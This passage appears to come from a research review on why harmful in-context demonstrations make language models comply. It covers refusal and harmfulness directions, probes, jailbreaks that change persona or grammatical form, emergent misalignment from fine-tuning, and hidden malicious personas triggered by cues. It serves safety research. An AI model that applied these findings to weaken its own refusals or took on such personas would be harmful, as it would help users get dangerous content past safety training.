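Sentence entrainment declines with model size, but this is evidence against exact repetition as the explanation only if larger models are more susceptible to harmful demonstrations. In the Qwen2.5 results, larger models are less susceptible, which would fit repetition quite well. Developers may also give models of different sizes different safety training, which could hide or reverse an effect of size.

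The two trends also come from different measurements. Entrainment is measured on text already in the prompt, while an answer to a new harmful request has to be mostly new text. Anil and colleagues measured probabilities for the Claude models, and these can rise without changing what a model writes. When Kim and colleagues added demonstrations to Llama-3.1-8B's prompt, harmful answers became steadily more probable, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. A fair comparison would measure entrainment and actual compliance in the same family of models, with the same safety training at every size.

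## Whether the model still represents the request as harmful

A model that complies after harmful demonstrations may still represent the request as harmful, or it may now treat it as ordinary. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers search the model's activations for signs that it represents the request as harmful. These signs seem to remain when someone rewords a harmful request and the model fails to refuse it. But as harmful demonstrations accumulate, the activations for a request become more like those for harmless requests. Both results could be true of the same model because the measurements behind them are so different.

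### How researchers find the directions

The usual method is to subtract one average from another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied it to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the markers that close the user's turn, just before the answer begins. For each layer and each of these positions, they calculated

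$$r = \bar{v}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{v}_{\text{harmless}},$$

where the bars stand for averages. If activations consisted of only two numbers, and averaged (5, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones, $r$ would be (4, 0).

This gave a candidate direction for every combination of layer and position. The team tested the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best without changing much else. When they erased this direction from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer. When they added it, models also refused harmless instructions, including one that declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

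Arditi and colleagues called this the refusal direction, but their two sets of instructions differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them. The subtraction picks up both differences. The reply about yoga could mean that the model had come to represent yoga as dangerous, or that it had started a refusal and then had to supply a reason.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't. This should isolate refusal better, although the refused prompts will usually also be more harmful. There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, some unrelated to safety, such as refusals of unclear requests. The directions differed between categories, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful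 requests and refusing too much.

An alternative to subtracting averages is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "harmful" from a model's activations. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 fairly small models, using 100 examples of each kind. A random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one about 98 per cent of the time. Some of the models were base models and others had been edited to remove refusals, so a model can distinguish the two kinds of request without any tendency to refuse harmful ones.

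### Harm and refusal at different positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the harmfulness and refusal signals by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last marker before the answer. They chose these positions because they had noticed that chat models refuse less often when the markers after the request are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those markers.

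The informative cases were the model's mistakes: the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, so accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests. Activations at the last marker grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse, and there the accepted harmful requests lay closer to accepted harmless ones.

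Subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, both measured at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between this direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a described request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction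 left it at "No". For a dangerous request, the model answered "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No".

The refusal direction thus pushed the model towards "No" even when that meant calling a dangerous request safe. In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making words of refusal more likely, and that models may have no deeper representation of declining. If so, refusal could be quite vulnerable to priming, because repeated demonstrations that open with an answer would make the model more likely to open with an answer instead of a refusal.

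The same team found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal.

### Three patterns in successful jailbreaks

*HARC* measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of jailbreak, none of them many-shot. It also measured harm and refusal during the answer, averaged over the first 32 tokens. The table describes successful jailbreaks at a late layer, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

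| What the jailbreak does | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Rephrases the request | Below that of harmless prompts | Active | Strong |
| Disguises the request as code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The persona jailbreak matters most here because it is an explicit instruction to play a different character. Under it, the model still represents the request as harmful but refusal is weak, as expected from an unscrupulous character. But Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern with other jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that the model has adopted a persona.

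The model complied with rephrased requests even though the refusal signal was active, so activity along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. The patterns were less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B, where persona and rephrasing prompts scored moderately to highly on both directions.

A measurement from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B could fail to separate harm from refusal, because the harm and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12. The same measurement might work in Qwen2.5-7B, where their similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network.

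The harm signal returned during the answer, even where it had been weak or absent before. A model can therefore fail to represent a request as harmful but still represent its own reply as harmful, though by then it is already complying.

### What a probe detects

A probe can score well without detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on harmful and ordinary prompts from public collections. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the same collections. Their accuracy fell sharply on harmful prompts from other collections, and was never higher than 42 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

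The team tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of each prompt but keeping its sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled most of the rewritten prompts harmful. When the team then paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of harmful requests in these collections.

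When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models themselves did much better, answering correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time on every collection tested. The information was available to the models, but the probes had picked up an easier cue. A harm probe is therefore convincing only if its harmless examples closely resemble its harmful ones, or if it still works when the phrasing changes.

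### Changing the form of a request

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal depends on phrasing. They started with 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones, all written as commands. Another model rewrote each request in seven other grammatical forms while keeping its meaning.

The team sent each request ten times to 16 chat models from eight families, and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten answers was harmful. For each model, the form that succeeded most often had an attack success rate 15 to 71 percentage points higher than the commands did. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the larger model was more vulnerable in three of the families.

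These figures apply to a determined user who tries several times and uses the form that works best. In Gemma-2-2B, the rise was 60 points by this measure but 24 when the model gave only its single most likely answer. Even 24 points is a large effect for a change that doesn't alter the meaning.

The failures did not seem to come from an inability to recognise harm. Klerings and colleagues trained a probe on commands only and tested it on all eight forms. Its accuracy was around 70 per cent on each, compared with 50 for guessing. Other probes score far higher, partly because the harmless requests here were so similar to the harmful ones, and averaging over every token and layer may also have diluted the signal. But the probe worked about as well on the new forms as on commands, so it had not simply learned one way of phrasing a request.

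The probe was 70 per cent accurate, so it made many errors, and the models might have complied with exactly the requests they didn't represent as harmful. This probably doesn't explain the difference in compliance between forms, though, because the probe made about as many errors on commands, which the models refused much more often.

### A grammatical feature that affects refusal

To find the cause, Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, each active for only a few inputs. They searched the early layers of Gemma-2-2B for features that responded to grammatical form and would strengthen the refusal signal if amplified. They focused on one whose automatically generated description refers to imperative verbs and commands.

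Without steering, the model gave 97 harmful answers to the reworded requests. Amplifying the feature turned all 97 into refusals, whereas amplifying random features turned an average of 18 per cent into refusals. Amplifying comparable features in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B produced refusals in 97 and 98 per cent of cases, respectively.

Random features are a weak comparison because the researchers selected the grammatical feature partly for its ability to strengthen refusal. They also amplified it enough to push the refusal signal above its usual level for refused requests. A fairer test would use features that affect refusal equally but have nothing to do with grammar. The experiment shows that this feature can cause refusals, but not how much of the natural difference between phrasings it explains.

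Turning the feature down had less effect. On commands that the model had refused, it led to harmful answers in 8 per cent of cases and harmless, evasive compliance in 23 per cent. The form of a command doesn't cause refusal by itself either, since the three models tested on everyday harmless commands refused at most 1 per cent of them. Refusal seems to depend on both apparent harm and familiar phrasing.

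### Retraining with varied phrasing

The likely source is the training data. In the data used to turn three families of models into assistants, 59 to 87 per cent of prompts ended in a command and the rest in a question. Klerings and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of safety examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

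| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Average of the seven other forms | 70 | 47 | 10 |
| Most successful form after training on commands | 90 | 85 | 8 |

Safety training on harmful requests phrased as commands taught the model to refuse commands, but did much less for requests in other forms. Training on varied examples cut the success rate of the most successful form from 85 to 8 per cent, with little effect on general abilities. However, the success rate of commands rose from 0 to 23 per cent, making them the most successful form. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the model saw too few safety examples phrased as commands, while the rest of its training data still rewarded obeying commands.

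This is stronger evidence than the steering result because the models differed only in their safety examples. But the same model rewrote both the training examples and the test requests, using the same set of forms, so the result doesn't show that varied training would protect against forms missing from the training examples.

### What this lends to the priming explanation

Klerings and colleagues changed the form of the request and used no demonstrations, so their results are not evidence that repetition makes models comply. They do answer the objection to priming that a trained refusal should be too robust for form alone to overcome. Changing the form was often enough to overcome refusal, even though the user was asking for the same thing and the prompt contained no new evidence about the assistant's character. A refusal can therefore fail without a change of goal.

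For priming to explain many-shot jailbreaking, the repeated form of earlier exchanges would also have to weaken refusal of a request whose wording stays the same. It isn't obvious how the grammatical feature could do this, since refusal should become more likely if a series of commands amplified it. Sentence structure also mattered little in Dai and Patel's experiments, where safe rewrites of harmful requests kept much of the structure but did not have the same effect as the originals. Any priming is more likely to act through the form of the answers, which Klerings and colleagues did not vary.

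### The drift towards harmless requests

Chen and colleagues kept the request fixed and put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before it. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the final token of each prompt. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which activations for harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations varied most, and plotted the test request's activations along those directions.

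With one demonstration, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved further toward the harmless side with each increase in the number of demonstrations, and with 16 it lay entirely on that side. Chen and colleagues base their argument against semantic priming on this steady movement, but priming could also produce it, because the effects of repeated primes add up.

The plot also may not measure harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the final token of the prompt, activations group by the model's response. A harmful request that the model is about to answer should therefore lie near harmless requests there, even if a strong harm signal remains at the end of the request. The drift might show only that the model is becoming more likely to comply, which its answers already show.

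The two plotted directions also capture the largest differences between the prompts, which may not be differences in harm. In similar plots by Wang and colleagues, harmful prompts clustered with harmless rewrites that had the same sentence structure. A prompt with 16 demonstrations is also longer and more repetitive than one with a single demonstration. Benign demonstrations might therefore cause some of the same movement, but Chen and colleagues varied only the number of harmful demonstrations.

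The plot is also an uncertain guide to behaviour. At 16 demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B's activations were already on the harmless side, yet with 32 the model gave harmful answers to fewer than half the requests in each of the two test collections. The model may have answered the plotted request more readily than most, but activations on the harmless side evidently don't mean that a model will usually comply.

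A related study suggests that this kind of drift is not just a product of the plotting method. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examined five conversations that moved gradually towards a harmful request. The researchers kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many earlier turns they gave the model. In Llama-3-8B, the first two principal components captured only 6.7 per cent of the variation in activations, so the researchers also trained a probe on the full activations. The probe showed the same trend, classifying fewer tokens of the answer as harmful when the model was given more of the conversation.

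This complicates the finding in *HARC* that the harm signal returns during the answer, since an innocent-looking conversation can apparently weaken the signal then too. The result also barely changed when Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into one user message. If the drift came from inferring the assistant's character from its earlier conduct, removing the assistant's labels might have weakened it, though the model could still have worked out from the text who was speaking. These conversations contained no run of harmful demonstrations, so they show only that context can change how a model represents a harmful answer.

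### Whether the findings conflict

The measurements by Klerings and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues have very little in common.

| | Klerings and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The wording of the request | The number of harmful demonstrations before it |
| Activations measured | All tokens and layers, averaged | The final token of the prompt |
| Method | A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless requests | Two directions along which the prompts vary most |
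| Result | Harm recognition about the same in every form | Movement towards harmless prompts |

Demonstrations could leave the harm signal intact at the end of the request while shifting the final token towards compliance. Both teams would then be right, and the drift would mostly reflect a loss of refusal.

Chen and colleagues compare the demonstrations to fine-tuning, which barely changed the harm signal in the models that Zhao and colleagues studied. If the comparison holds, the signal should also survive the demonstrations.

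Demonstrations may instead change how the model represents the request, which rewording alone does not seem to do. This is plausible because whether a request is harmful often depends on context, and 16 exchanges supply much more context than a change of grammar. The evidence slightly favors a loss of refusal, since refusal is easiest to detect at the final token, but nobody appears to have measured the harmfulness and refusal signals separately as harmful demonstrations accumulate.

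### What each pattern would mean

If the model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse, the cause could be priming, an unscrupulous persona or weakened refusal. If it no longer represents the request as harmful, it may have reinterpreted the request, for example by inferring that the user who asks about the red parcel bought all the presents. Forty similar exchanges might also have made the question look routine. A new, indiscreet persona could also explain the change, because a model may stop representing the difference between secrets and other facts once that difference no longer helps it predict the assistant's next line. Neither result by itself shows that the model's goal has changed.

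Recognition and refusal also don't fully determine the output, since the model still has to produce the harmful content. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that this depends on a separate mechanism. In two Qwen models that had been pruned, meaning some of their weights were removed, the harmfulness of the answers barely changed as demonstrations increased from 0 to 256, while in the original models it rose. The paper also warns that some judges count harmful text repeated from the demonstrations as compliance, even when the model hasn't answered the request.

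A better experiment would measure the model's activations along the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and along the refusal direction at the last marker as harmful demonstrations are added. It would compare the results with those from benign demonstrations and filler of the same length. If the harmfulness signal faded, researchers could restore it by steering. If refusals then returned, that would show that losing the signal had contributed to the compliance. It would also be useful to ask the model directly whether the request could cause harm, but the demonstrations might influence that answer too.

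## Whether behaviour changes beyond the demonstrated task

A model's answers to unrelated questions might show whether harmful demonstrations have changed its goal, even if its activations do not. For example, if a prompt contains forty disclosures about parcels, researchers can test whether the model's advice about a flatmate's diary also changes. Researchers have often seen narrow training change a model's behaviour this broadly, and a few have produced similar changes with examples in a prompt. But most of those prompts gave much clearer evidence about the speaker's character than harmful demonstrations usually do.

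### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence comes from fine-tuning. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) found that training a model on untruthful answers made it less truthful about unrelated facts. Betley and colleagues reported the first case of emergent misalignment in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws led models to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The models gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

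Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when models were fine-tuned on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course. The models were still learning to write nearly identical code, so the code alone can't explain the change. Marks and colleagues think the change depends on what the code suggests about its author. Someone who slips security flaws into a program unasked may well be malicious, while someone who writes the same program for a lesson is just being helpful. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches bullying, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

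Researchers could apply the same test to harmful demonstrations. In one version of the parcel script, the user would have bought the presents and forgotten which is which. In the other, the user would be about to receive them. The assistant's answers could be identical in both. If only the second version made the model's advice about diaries worse, the form of the answers could not be the reason.

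The effect of the author's apparent purpose may be weaker in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each version of the code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after the ordinary version and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational one, the opposite of the expected pattern. At the first step of training, the ordinary version did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push that both versions shared.

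Another possibility is that narrow fine-tuning just erodes safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes. This would be the fine-tuning counterpart of weakened refusal. Some erosion probably occurs. In the experiments by Costa and Vicente, fine-tuning a large Qwen model on secure code lowered its alignment score from 93 to 82 out of 100. But insecure code lowered it to 61, and in GPT-4.1 secure code had no effect while insecure code lowered the score from 93 to 42. Erosion that depends this much on the content of the examples is hard to distinguish from a change of persona.

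It also matters whether the bad content comes from an assistant. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on instructions and responses generated from the same documents did. A model may treat a nasty document as evidence about the world and a nasty reply as evidence about the assistant. But replies are also much closer in form to the test questions, which could also explain the difference.

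### How evenly the change spreads

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour most on questions similar to the training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested a small model, OLMo 3 7B, after fine-tuning it on wrong career advice. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, which most resembled the training data, and less common on questions about everyday relationships or the model's view of the world. If fine-tuning had simply replaced the assistant with a villain, we might expect bad answers to every kind of question.

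Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this more systematically. They used the original model's activations to calculate how far each of 822 user questions lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. The further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it is based on averages over groups of up to 20 questions and comes from the layer that worked best, but the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations.

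Format also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. On average, the rewritten data caused about half as much misalignment as the original data.

They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data rather than the adoption of an evil persona. The gradual decline resembles priming, which is stronger between sentences with related meanings. However, a persona need not affect every answer equally. An indiscreet assistant would behave worst when asked about a secret, slightly badly when asked about a friend, and normally when asked how to boil an egg. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions that are far from the examples in topic and wording but still give the supposed persona a chance to misbehave.

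### Openly evil demonstrations

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so these results may not carry over to prompts. Li and colleagues cite *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, in which Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples in a prompt can also make models broadly misaligned. In their own experiment, Li and colleagues used broad examples. They gave four models eight demonstrations in which the assistant gave evil answers to the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study, followed by one of 2,000 ordinary questions from real users.

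The answers averaged an evil score of 17.5, compared with 27.7 for models fine-tuned on insecure code and 49.9 for models explicitly instructed to be evil. A handful of demonstrations can therefore affect answers to unrelated questions. But these demonstrations were openly malicious, whereas an answer to a harmful request may be polite and businesslike. A model could also keep the same menacing tone without changing its aims, and a judge looking for evil would probably notice the tone.

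Li and colleagues argue that this kind of change differs from emergent misalignment because it did not weaken with distance. In these four models, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.75 after fine-tuning, +0.43 with the demonstrations and −0.08 with the instruction.

The comparison is less informative than it looks because Li and colleagues appear to have measured distance from the insecure code in every case, even though the demonstrations contained no code. Ordinary questions that are far from code are probably closer to open-ended questions like those in the demonstrations. The same decline with distance could therefore appear as a positive correlation because distance was measured from the wrong starting point. The averages also hide large differences between models. For OLMo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while for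 Gemma it was +0.69 with the evil instruction.

### Harmless facts about a famous person

*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that avoid the problem of an evil tone. The demonstrations are short questions and answers in which the speaker gives harmless facts about himself, such as where he was born and what music he likes. No single fact identifies him, but together they fit Adolf Hitler.

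The researchers varied the number of facts in the prompt, up to 32. They then asked five questions about identity, such as the speaker's name and year of birth, or five unrelated questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, and another model judged the answers.

Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler about half the time after around six facts and almost always after 15. Its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100, and Berczi and colleagues report a score between 20 and 30 for the prompts with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 took on the identity in about 90 per cent of answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. The shift in identity followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues predicted from belief updating, and the alignment score fell as identification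 with Hitler became more frequent.

This result is the strongest evidence in this area that examples in a prompt can change the character behind a model's answers. The prompt contained no harmful answer to copy and no harmful request. Repeating the form of the examples could make the model give short answers about itself, but it could not supply views on how to rule the world. A loss of refusal could not explain those views either, because the model would normally answer these questions.

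The size of the change depends on the questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, including some about daily life and science, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74. On many of those questions, the character had little opportunity to differ from an ordinary assistant.

Berczi and colleagues also tried examples on other subjects, with very mixed results.

| Subject of the examples | Effect on later answers |
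|---|---|
| The Terminator in 1984, when he is a killer | About 30 per cent evil answers from Llama, and 70 to 79 per cent from GPT-4.1 |
| The Terminator in 1995, when he is a protector | About 2 to 8 per cent evil answers from both models |
| US presidents such as Lincoln | 40 to 60 per cent of answers related to the president |
| German cities | Essentially none |
| Israeli dishes | Essentially none |
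| Old names for birds | Essentially none |

The two Terminator results involve the same films, the same character and much of the same vocabulary. If the examples had only primed ideas about killer robots, both dates should have produced a fair number of evil answers.

The datasets that failed in prompts had worked in fine-tuning. In the original study, *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Prompts with as many as 90 examples did not have this effect.

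Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can call up a persona only if the persona is coherent and common in the pretraining data, which contains much text about Hitler but very little by people known mainly for using old bird names. The prompts may instead have needed more examples, or fine-tuning may be able to build a connection that a prompt can only use if it already exists. In any of these cases, broad changes after fine-tuning are not enough to predict broad changes after demonstrations.

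These failures also count against a very general form of priming. Tone apparently doesn't spread easily from one subject to another, at least in these models. If it did, ninety old-fashioned bird names should make an old-fashioned style more likely on other subjects.

Whether harmful demonstrations change a model's behaviour on other tasks depends on which character they suggest. Crime novels are full of unscrupulous experts, so a model has plenty of material for that character. An assistant that politely answers everything, harmful or not, may have appeared less often in the training data, but it differs only slightly from the assistant the model already portrays. If a model infers that kind of assistant, its answers to ordinary questions might hardly change.

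### Personas without related meanings

Facts about Hitler could still prime related meanings. They are associated with a time, a place and a set of opinions, which could make certain answers more likely without the model adopting a persona. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tried to rule this out by using examples with no relevant meaning.

Radmard first had a model with a misaligned or an aligned persona answer "Yes" or "No" to nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. Radmard then placed a series of these questions and answers in a new conversation, without the original persona, and measured how likely the model was to give safe or unsafe advice. For comparison, Radmard also tested the same questions in the same order with random answers.

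In most cases, answers from the misaligned persona made unsafe advice more likely. Both conversations contained the same strange questions and differed only in the one-word answers, so related meanings are unlikely to explain the effect. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes it to a tendency towards self-consistency, in which a model infers from its earlier answers which persona it has been expressing and keeps expressing it.

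Radmard selected the nonsense questions that best distinguished the two personas, so the effect is probably much larger than it would be with arbitrary questions. Radmard also measured the probabilities of prewritten advice, not what the model itself wrote. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were patchy, with barely any effect on financial advice.

Mistral Small 24B behaved unexpectedly when Radmard left the misaligned instructions out of the first stage but kept the dangerous advice they had produced. The "Yes" and "No" answers later made the model's advice safer. Radmard suggests that the model had reacted to the unexplained bad advice by adopting a defensive persona. If that is right, a run of harmful answers does not always make a model more like the character who gave them. A defensive reaction could also help explain why some models comply less after harmful demonstrations, although a result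 that can go in either direction is hard to use as evidence for any theory.

### Playing a part

A model can also infer a character from the examples and then play that character. Berczi and colleagues saw signs of this in some answers, where the model indicated that it was imitating someone, sometimes by speaking as the person and sometimes by describing the person from outside. Other answers gave no such indication.

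In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a new persona changes what a model represents as true. They gave models the personas of historical figures, such as Darwin, who held some beliefs now known to be false. They then used a probe to measure how true those beliefs looked in the model's activations, on a scale where 0 was typical of false statements and 1 was typical of true ones.

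Instructions and in-context examples changed what the models said but barely changed what they represented as true. Fine-tuning on a historical persona had a similar result, moving the period's false beliefs up the scale by only 0.05 in Llama 3.3 70B. Emergent misalignment had a much larger effect, moving false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities up by 0.28.

The models' behaviour showed the same difference. The researchers wrote a false claim into the model's own turn and then asked whether it was sure. The model fine-tuned on a historical persona defended such claims 14 per cent of the time, and the emergently misaligned model did so 56 per cent of the time. Extra training does not explain the gap, which remained when Sturgeon and colleagues trained characters on the same number of examples.

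This is a good reason to be careful about using emergent misalignment to predict the effects of prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the characters differed as well as the methods. The experiment did not include a prompt for the malicious persona that fine-tuning had produced, and denying an atrocity is a different kind of falsehood from believing an outdated theory of light. But if the result also holds for malicious characters, demonstrations may lead a model to play a character without changing much of what it represents about the world.

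Acting a part would still count as changed intent in the sense used here, since the character's aims determine the answers. It would also fit the finding that a model can comply while still representing a request as harmful. Whether the model is acting a part matters more for how long the change lasts. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona followed more harmful requests than usual at the start of a long dialogue, then gradually returned towards their normal behaviour. The effect of harmful demonstrations might not fade in this way, because each one gives the model fresh evidence for the new character. Models with personas also refused more harmless requests than usual, so taking on a character doesn't simply make a model more willing to help.

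### Persona directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for a change of persona in a model's activations. *The Assistant Axis* did this with three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how much it is acting like its usual self.

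They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 in each of four subject areas. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI, even without any attempt at a jailbreak.

To see whether drift affects safety, the researchers asked a model to play a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the role had moved the model from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel, although both roles were about equally far from the assistant, so the axis measures how unusual a character is rather than how malicious.

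These findings suggest that harmful demonstrations could cause drift, but they also give reasons to doubt it. Many harmful requests are practical how-to questions or small, well-defined tasks, which were among the messages that kept models at the assistant end. A model might answer dozens of them in the tone of a helpful consultant and barely move along the axis. The latest user message also explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, which leaves less of it to be explained by a slow build-up over many turns. This measurement could easily miss a character that differs from the assistant only in what it will agree to do. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that in two small models the direction for a compliant persona was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis.

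Directions for specific traits may be more useful. Marks and colleagues describe research on "persona vectors", directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy. Fine-tuning, instructions and in-context examples of a trait can all move a model along the same vector. This supports the idea that prompts and fine-tuning act on shared representations of character, even if fine-tuning has a deeper effect. But a model could follow in-context examples of compliance, which differ from examples of evil, without moving along the evil vector.

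### Removing a persona subspace

The strongest evidence that representations of character cause emergent misalignment comes from Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf had the model read the same responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Since the responses were identical, the differences in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. Nadaf used these differences to extract a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each of four unrelated subjects. The four subspaces overlapped far more than chance would predict.

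Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations. The table gives the share of misaligned answers across a wide range of questions.

| Treatment of the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
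| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added (strongest coherent dose) | 45.4% |

The persona subspace existed before the fine-tuning, and adding it produced misalignment in a model that had not been trained on the bad advice. This fits the view that narrow training uses characters the model can already represent. Style does not seem to explain the effect, because the persona subspace overlapped only slightly with one Nadaf built from differences in style.

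But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. In the trained subject, the share of answers that followed the training fell from 90 per cent to zero. The experiment therefore does not show that researchers can remove the broad change and keep the narrow behaviour, as they could if task and character were cleanly separate. Nadaf points out that giving reckless advice on one subject may be part of the reckless character. The random subspace is also a fairly weak control, because it probably carried much less of the model's normal activity.

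When Nadaf instead removed the subspace after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. So in this one model, most of the misbehaviour could continue without the directions that had been necessary for learning it.

Nadaf found the subspace by changing a description in the prompt, so we know that a prompt can move the model along it. Researchers could measure whether harmful demonstrations do the same. If so, they could suppress the subspace to see whether refusals return, as already proposed for persona directions.

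### A persona tied to one context

Normal answers to unrelated questions would not rule out changed intent, because a model can confine a persona to part of a conversation. Berczi and colleagues mixed the facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary answers from an AI assistant, and put markers around one of the two kinds. When the facts had the markers, the model took on the persona for almost every question that also had them, and stayed closer to the normal assistant for questions without them. When the researchers moved the markers to the ordinary answers, the effect reversed.

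Fine-tuning can create the same division. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to express a malicious character only when a cue was present. Without the cue the models behaved almost normally, so ordinary tests would have missed the character.

Evidence against a persona can also stay confined to one context. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to take on the Hitler persona in response to a marker, then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. The persona's rate fell from 60 per cent to zero when those answers carried the marker, but rose to 72 per cent when they didn't. The model seems to have learned separately who was speaking in each context.

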